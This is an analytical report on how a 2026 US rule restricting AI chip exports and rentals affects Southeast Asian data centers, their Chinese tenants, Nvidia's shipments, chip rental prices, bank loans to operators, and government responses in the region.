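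This arrangement also helps explain why so many tenants are unknown, since the landlord's lease may name only the neocloud. Banks are now pressing clients to disclose who uses their chips, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres* (2026). The clients' answers could narrow the 32% to 63% range, though banks may not publish them.

### Bridge, DayOne and their owners

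Garcia Herrero expects owners to lose more than lenders, and the example supports this. When the landlord refills the building at a lower rent, the building's value falls from $1,200 million to $1,040 million. The banks still get their $600 million, but the owner's stake, which is what remains after the debt, falls from $600 million to $440 million, a loss of 27%.

Bridge and DayOne, the two largest China-linked operators, together hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten biggest operators. Both depend on China mainly through ByteDance, so a decision by that one company could affect both at once. Their share of the region's total capacity is smaller. If the top ten ran 70% of the total, for instance, Bridge and DayOne would have about a quarter of it.

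American private-equity firms own four of the ten largest operators. One of them, Bain Capital, owns Bridge, whose capacity is among the most dependent on China. Garcia Herrero says the exclusion for US companies does not apply to China-linked operators. Bain's ownership might let Bridge argue that its ultimate parent is American, but this would matter little for space where tenants bring their own chips, since the exclusion depends on who receives the chips. Serving ByteDance would require a data-center license either way.

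The rule comes at a bad time for the four American owners, all of which are considering sales. Private-equity firms make much of their profit by selling companies for more than they paid, and buyers can now demand a discount for uncertainty about tenants. CFi.CN reports that DayOne has paused its plans for a US share listing, and that a group including Blackstone may lower its offer for a portfolio of Asia-Pacific data centers. Owners that can wait until BIS has decided some license applications may avoid selling when prices are lowest.

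### The claim that half of future capacity may not arrive

On 25 November, Mustaffa quoted a Shanghai-based source who said that up to half of signed future data-center capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rule.

The source is one unnamed former manager of a data-center project in Malaysia, who did not cite a survey or a list of projects. He reasoned that operators may have signed contracts for large amounts of electricity ahead of demand and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. His worst-case figure of half of all future capacity assumes that every operator did this, that all the Chinese clients withdraw and that nobody replaces them.

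He said operators sign up for more electricity than they are sure to need because locking in the price can earn them more than they would pay in penalties for leaving electricity unused. Some of the signed capacity was therefore speculative, and operators might have abandoned it even without the rule.

Malaysia's investment minister, Johari Ghani, said on 4 November that the country's 117 data centers had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That averages about 200 megawatts each, the size of a very large campus, so the total probably reflects what the sites might eventually draw, not what they draw now.

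The claim of "half" is a prediction about future projects, and it assumes that all exposed projects will be lost. Garcia Herrero's range of 32% to 63% describes who owns or uses capacity, mostly in buildings that already operate, so the claim does not confirm her figures.

Other specialists quoted in those weeks were more cautious and did not give a similar percentage. Samuel Tan, who runs Olive Tree Property Consultants in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but that capital "has not fled the market". He expected projects to have trouble getting funding if they rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply with the rule. CreditSights looked at bank lending and did not estimate how much construction would be canceled. CFi.CN cites people in the industry who expect the rule to slow construction noticeably but not stop it.

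Their view fits the evidence better than a loss of half. Dealogic's figures show record borrowing in 2026, but almost all of it came before the rule, so they don't show which view is right.

### Whether American companies could fill the space

Landlords' best hope is that American hyperscalers take over the space Chinese tenants leave. The five-country exclusion favors the hyperscalers, and OCBC's experience suggests they already rent a lot of space in the region. A finished building with power is also attractive to a company that would otherwise wait years for a new one.

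The first difficulty is the amount of space that other tenants would have to fill. At Garcia Herrero's lower bound, they use at most 68 of every 100 megawatts and would have to expand by 47% to fill the remaining 32. At the upper bound, they use only 37 and would have to expand by 170%. Most of that growth would have to come from American companies, because others need a license for new chips. Both figures are extreme cases that assume every Chinese tenant leaves. If half of them stayed, the 47% would fall to about 24%, or to about 19% if the remaining Chinese tenants also expanded (16 ÷ 84).

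To fill 32 megawatts, the new tenants would need roughly 25,000 H100s in about 3,100 servers, ignoring the power for cooling. At $400,000 per server, these would cost around $1.3 billion. A hyperscaler could send new chips to Johor instead of Ohio, but while chips are scarce it will do so only if the site suits it better. It could also take over chips that a neocloud has already installed, and the exclusion should cover that transfer because the recipient is American.

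The building also has to suit the tenant. Nvidia's newest racks draw more than 100 kilowatts each and need liquid cooling, so landlords may have to rebuild halls designed for older servers. Location matters more for services that must respond quickly to nearby users than for training, which can run almost anywhere with cheap power. American companies may also prefer to build their own data centers, as they often do in the United States.

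Existing contracts could slow the change of tenants. A landlord can't promise space to Microsoft while ByteDance holds the lease, and ByteDance may want to keep the lease until BIS rules on a license. The operator normally keeps the power contract, which helps only if the grid can deliver the electricity. A hyperscaler will probably also ask who else uses the site, particularly after the Megaspeed scandal.

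In February, the data-center operator Bridge told lenders that the cloud company Zenlayer had replaced Megaspeed, a tenant under suspicion, at a Malaysian data center. This is little evidence of how easily landlords could replace many Chinese tenants at once, because it involved one customer at one site, and a cloud company there could still rent to Chinese users without a license at the time.

Wong (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s AI data center bets turning into stranded assets*, takes the opposite view and argues that losing loans and servers at the same time could turn the boom to bust. An asset is "stranded" when its owner can no longer earn enough from it to justify what it cost. Wong's account of the rule contains errors, including a 1 December enforcement date, and gives little weight to the exclusion for American buyers. But the danger is real for a project that can't be built without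 both new loans and a Chinese tenant.

American demand is most likely to help the owners of finished buildings that have power and can hold the latest servers. It would help much less for a developer in Johor that has only signed for electricity and started digging. A hyperscaler can choose among many such sites, including in countries where neither it nor its neighbors need a five-country license, and it can insist on a lower rent.

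## What companies and governments reported about shipments, leases and investment

The Financial Times reported on 26 November 2026, a week after the rule took effect, that Nvidia had instructed the companies that build servers around its chips to halt deliveries to four countries: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. In the same week, other news organizations reported that data centers with Chinese customers were trying to sell chips or rent them to American companies, and that banks were delaying loans.

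These reports cover deliveries, prices and contracts, so they reflect the rule's effects on business more directly than share prices or forecasts do. But many rely on anonymous sources. The table labels a report "named" if it comes from an identified person in the industry, and "anonymous" if the journalists did not identify their sources.

| Reported change | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia halts server shipments to four countries | Three unnamed people | Anonymous report |
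| Chip sellers refuse cloud companies with Chinese customers | Two unnamed people | Anonymous report |
| Thousands of B300 chips come up for sale | President of a chip marketplace, two unnamed people | Named report |
| Asian data centers offer spare computing to US buyers | Chief executive of a computing exchange | Named report |
| Rent for a B300 falls 7% | The same exchange's price index | Company statement |
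| Banks and funds delay or leave loans | Unnamed bankers and others | Anonymous report |
| Nvidia reviews some past shipments | Notice to the US securities regulator | Company statement |
| Expensive servers reach China through Southeast Asia | Trade statistics, interpreted by SemiAnalysis | Official data, private interpretation |

### The halt in server shipments

Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of the Financial Times story. It was unclear whether deliveries would resume once the companies worked out how to comply with the rule. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately reply to Reuters.

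Nanos and colleagues attribute the same news to the Korean outlet Chosun Biz. Both versions describe one instruction about the same four countries, so they may well come from the same few people, and counting them as two confirmations would be a mistake. Wong called the Financial Times story a "single-source scoop", although it cites three people.

The halt is credible because the law now requires something very similar. BIS is very unlikely to have approved many applications for the five-country license in a week, so most deliveries to buyers without an American parent would have been illegal.

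It is less clear whether Nvidia also stopped deliveries to American buyers. If it did, it went further than the rule requires, perhaps because its partners were not ready to file the monthly reports that the exclusion depends on. The reported halt does not include Brazil, where the same license applies, possibly because server makers have few orders there.

Nvidia might have paused new shipments even without the new rule, because it was already reviewing past ones, though the choice of countries suggests that the five-country license was the reason. On 4 December it notified the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could not file its third-quarter report on time, according to the Taiwanese portal yam News. It disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls and said it was investigating whether Jensen Huang had a conflict of interest. It was also reviewing some shipments of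 controlled products involving Taiwan. Its shares fell 7.81% that day.

The delay also affects the evidence, because a listed company would normally disclose a large interruption to sales in its quarterly report. The closest thing to a company statement on the rule's effect dates from 17 November, before the reported halt. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was still studying the controls and expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). If Kress is right, Nvidia can sell the held-back servers elsewhere, and most of the harm falls on the buyers in Southeast Asia.

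### New conditions for cloud companies

Companies that sell Nvidia chips have told neoclouds they will not supply them if any of the computing will go to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report of 26 November cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

The sellers' new condition is stricter than the rule. Suppose a neocloud in Japan has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 500 are below the threshold of 758, so the neocloud needs no data-center license, but a seller that applies the condition would still refuse to supply it. Sellers may prefer a complete ban because they cannot easily check how many chips a customer rents out or to whom, and they risk penalties for mistakes.

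Nvidia had begun to limit Chinese rentals before BIS acted. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that Nvidia wanted its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. CNBC instead reported that Nvidia would refuse to supply anyone who rents more than half their chips to Chinese companies. The neocloud in the example rents a quarter of its chips to the Chinese developer, so it would meet the limit CNBC described. It would also meet the revenue limit, unless the developer pays far more per chip than the other customers.

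Some Chinese companies were therefore likely to lose rented computing in November even without the rule. The change from "no more than half" to "none" came afterward, most likely because of the rule.

### Chips for sale and lower rents

Jack Duhamel, president of the chip marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that the rule had directly caused a surge in Nvidia chips for sale. One seller told GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. Two other people said the chips had been intended for data centers that rent to Chinese companies. Stan reports that the offers included thousands of B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced processors. Nvidia declined to comment.

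Chips offered for sale may not sell, and a marketplace benefits from news that it has scarce chips available. The quantity is also small for the industry. A server with eight B300s draws about 14 kilowatts, so 5,000 of the chips would need about 9 megawatts, less than a twentieth of the power of a 200-megawatt campus. The evidence shows that some owners want to give up contracts or equipment meant for Chinese customers, but it doesn't show how many.

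Other owners are keeping their chips and looking for new customers to rent them. Ronit Jain runs Liquid Compute, a New York startup building an exchange for computing power. The company says it follows more than 200 data-center companies. Jain told Bloomberg that Asia-Pacific neoclouds with Chinese customers had spare capacity and were "trying to broker it into the US", according to Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. Jain would not name buyers or sellers.

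Liquid Compute's index supports this to some extent. Renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November:

(7.72 − 7.19) ÷ 7.72 ≈ 6.9%

For an owner of 1,000 chips in use all year, the fall would cut annual rent by about $4.6 million, from $67.6 million. But BIS released the rule late in the month, and the index gives only the prices at the start and end of the month, so the fall may have begun before the release. The November price was still 58% above the $4.55 of a year earlier.

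Delivery times suggest that chips remain scarce overall. New orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to Taiwan's China Times. A region can have spare chips during a worldwide shortage if American buyers are reluctant to use chips located there. If those buyers change their minds, rental prices for chips in Asia should recover quickly.

A B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on the gray market in Shenzhen, China, about eight times the average price SemiAnalysis found for servers in Southeast Asian trade data. The older ban on direct sales probably explains most of this gap, since Udinmwen wrote of a "$2.8 million chip markup" before the November rule. The gap gives smugglers a strong reason to buy any chips that data centers give up.

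### Delayed loans

Reports on lending name six borrowers. Their loans come to about $11.5 billion, and nobody has reported that a borrower canceled a project.

| Borrower and site | Amount | Chinese customer | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some lenders wait for further checks |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Banks cannot sell parts of the loan |
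| PaleBlueDot, South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Lenders ask whether it needs a license |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several banks reassess the loan |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declines to take part |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent, expected | A private credit fund steps back |

Each customer is either existing or intended. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) recounts Bloomberg's 25 November report on four of these loans, worth $7.8 billion. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes the GMI Cloud loan, which would have paid for Nvidia chips. The details for Zankore and PaleBlueDot come mainly from the Reuters story in AsiaOne. Most of the borrowers and lenders Reuters approached declined to comment or did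 not reply.

The total overstates how much new money is at risk because it includes the full $6.6 billion of Bridge's enlarged loan. The Star's *Bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips* (2026) puts an earlier loan to Bridge, for a site in Malaysia, at $2.8 billion. If this is the loan that Bridge wants to enlarge, the new money is $3.8 billion, and the total for the six loans falls to about $8.7 billion.

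Three of the loans had problems before the rule could have caused them, or so soon afterward that other causes are plausible:

- **Bridge.** Citigroup and JPMorgan had already written terms on US chip rules into the proposed loan. Their New York head offices made that decision before the news about Jensen Huang and Megaspeed broke, Dina reports.

- **Zankore.** The five banks that underwrote the loan had planned to sell parts of it to other lenders by the end of October, and missed that date. Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, also blames unfinished terms for a guarantee from Nvidia.
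- **Aolani.** Bloomberg reported on 18 November, two days after the rule's release, that the loan had frozen and that five lenders were discussing whether to leave. The Nvidia scandal may have started those discussions.

The other three loans, to PaleBlueDot, Digital Halo and GMI Cloud, total about $1.3 billion, or 11% of the total. They are the loans most likely to show an effect of the rule alone. The rule probably made the larger delays worse, but it did not start all of them. Some banks had been nervous for much longer. The Star reported in January that a Western bank had turned down a data-center loan for fear of American pushback.

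Zankore's case shows how the rule can hold up a project that has no known Chinese customer. The company planned to install Nvidia chips in Indonesia and reach one gigawatt of capacity within three years (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). Nvidia agreed that for six years it would buy any computing capacity Zankore could not sell, up to 100 megawatts, a tenth of the planned total. The agreement protects lenders if customers are scarce, but not if BIS refuses the license and the chips never arrive, a risk the banks are now asking about.

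On 18 November, Dina reported that about a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders had told Bloomberg their firms had not changed their loan terms. A week later, more than a dozen bankers told Bloomberg that they were waiting for answers about the curbs and that the uncertainty would delay deals. The two groups may not be the same people, but the change in their accounts is consistent with lenders having read the rule by then and begun to check their clients.

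Banks may now ask to see a US license before they release money for chips, Manoj Purush of Reed Smith told Reuters. Data-center operators may also ask customers to identify the final users and report changes in ownership. DBS was arranging for investors to take on the risk of about $1 billion of existing loans, and the deal slowed after the news, according to CFi.CN. But bankers and analysts told Reuters that lenders were not retreating from the region, because loans to the right borrowers remained profitable.

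Singapore bankers expect lending for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, Faisal reports. The first license decisions could shorten or lengthen the slowdown.

### What SemiAnalysis counted

In early December, SemiAnalysis reported at least $11 billion of trade in 2026, based on customs statistics, and a separate figure of $12.58 billion for AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or canceled after the rule.

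The $11 billion figure describes servers that apparently reached China, mostly before BIS acted, so it does not measure an effect of the rule. Nanos and colleagues say it comes from public trade statistics, which cannot record a paused loan. It should therefore not be read as the total cost of the halted shipments, chip sales and paused loans they describe just before giving it.

The method starts from the value and number of servers in each country's trade records. Dividing one by the other gives an average price, which depends on the mix of expensive AI servers and cheap ordinary ones:

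average price = *p* × AI server price + (1 − *p*) × ordinary server price

Here *p* is the share of AI servers in the shipment. Suppose an AI server costs $500,000 and an ordinary one $10,000. An average of $400,000, the middle of the range SemiAnalysis found, then gives:

*p* = (400,000 − 10,000) ÷ (500,000 − 10,000) ≈ 80%

AI servers would make up 80% of the machines and more than 99% of the value. The share of value hardly depends on the assumed prices. If the expensive items were whole racks at $4 million each, they would make up only about 10% of the units but still 98% of the value. The method is therefore a good way to show that most of the money went on AI equipment, but a worse way to count machines.

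The average server price doesn't show which AI chips the servers held. It rose sharply in 2026, and licensed sales could have contributed, because BIS has been able to license H200-class chips for China since that January and servers full of H200s are also expensive. But a seller with a license would have little reason to ship through Malaysia or Indonesia, so legal sales probably explain only a small part of the rise.

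Nanos and colleagues also note that the average price of servers in the trade with China is higher than that of servers going to the United States. This suggests that AI servers are a larger share of the trade with China, but not that there are more of them. At the prices above, 10,000 servers averaging $200,000 would include about 3,900 AI servers, while 100 servers averaging $400,000 would include 80.

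China records imports by where they were made, so the mismatch with Taiwan's figures shows only that servers took an indirect route. If Taiwan ships 100 servers at $400,000 each to Malaysia and the buyer sends 40 on to China, Taiwan records $40 million of exports to Malaysia and none to China, while China records $16 million of imports from Taiwan. The same kind of gap would appear if ordinary servers were sent this way.

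SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. The $11 billion in the customs data would buy about 27,500 servers, which draw roughly 280 to 385 megawatts depending on the model, or only a fifth to a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years and other routes. For those, the firm relies partly on private sources, which readers cannot check as they can the public statistics. The article also advertises the trade data and chip-supply model that SemiAnalysis sells.

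The $12.58 billion figure is not a reliable measure of the rule's effect because its components are unknown. It comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of the partly paywalled article. The summary does not separate delays from cancellations or list the deals. The six loans above total $11.5 billion, so SemiAnalysis may have counted many of the same projects, and adding its figure to the loans could count them twice. Delayed business may also go ahead later, and a new contract in the United States may replace a canceled one in Malaysia.

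Customs data may be more useful for judging the halt in shipments. If Nvidia's partners stopped shipping, Taiwan's server exports to the four countries should fall sharply in December, and its exports to the United States may rise. The effect would be much smaller in November's figures, because the rule was in force for only the last twelve days.

### How governments responded

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly opposed the rule in its first days. Singapore's digital and trade ministries said they were studying it and speaking to affected companies (Garekar 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They were also discussing its scope with US authorities and looking for ways to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". This suggests that Singapore wants easier licensing for companies it can vouch for, which would reduce the advantage of American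 cloud companies there.

Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" and would examine companies more closely, especially data centers, because it did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking the industry how it might affect operations and investment. Ang reports both responses but does not quote any Brazilian official.

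Malaysia went further and told 117 approved data-center projects to comply with the rule, according to a Financial Times report that Stan cites. Earlier in November, the investment minister had also put the number of data centers in the country at 117, so the instruction seems to have gone to every approved project. Before the rule, Malaysia had already begun checking whether companies had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done it legally.

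Beijing has threatened countermeasures, Stan reports.

Companies with American parents had less to fear from the rule. On 17 November, the day after BIS announced it, the American data-center provider Digital Realty launched a new AI laboratory in Singapore as planned, though it must have arranged the event well before the announcement. Serene Nah, who heads the company's Asia-Pacific business, said at the launch that "it's still an interim rule".

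Experts told CNA that the curbs could damage the region's reputation and AI ambitions, but also saw a chance to strengthen oversight. Better oversight could help keep investment because BIS decides applications case by case, and may approve more of them where it trusts local authorities to find diverted chips. Banks also want proof of who uses the chips, and official inspections could provide some of it at a lower cost than each lender's own checks.

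Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* describes inadequate domestic export controls as one of the region's main difficulties. Ang reports that when Indonesian officials inspected Megaspeed's local offices earlier in 2026, they found unused server racks with no processors, which suggests nobody ever installed the chips there. Regular inspections might have found this sooner.

Local governments cannot handle all the oversight themselves. Singapore's home affairs ministry says US authorities gave its investigations little help despite repeated requests, especially concerning Supermicro. Stricter checks would also cost operators money and drive away some Chinese tenants. Whether the region gains depends on BIS rewarding good oversight with licenses, and BIS has not had time to show whether it will.

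### Power, water and earlier US pressure

Some data-center projects in Malaysia would have slowed even without the rule. The government was slowing the industry's growth because of limits on power and water, according to *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China’s AI chip access*. Under pressure from Washington, the government was also tightening controls on the movement of American chips. Chinese operators had begun to restructure their overseas businesses.

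On 31 May 2026, BIS restated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licenses to buy advanced chips. Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* reported that analysts still considered Malaysia "largely insulated", but saw a higher risk for parts of the industry if large Chinese cloud companies slowed down. The November rule makes that risk much more serious because it restricts renting as well as buying.

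Local shortages probably did not delay the six loans, because the lenders reportedly asked about chips, licenses and customers. Construction delays will be harder to explain, because a developer in Johor that postpones a building in 2027 may lack a grid connection, a Chinese tenant, a loan or all three.

Comparing projects by customer would help separate the rule's effects from those of local limits and weaker demand for AI. A shortage of power or water affects every new data center in the same area, whoever rents it, while the rule mainly affects sites with Chinese tenants and non-American buyers of chips. If projects for American hyperscalers go ahead while similar projects nearby for other customers stall, the rule is the more likely cause. If both slow down, local limits or weaker demand probably matter more.
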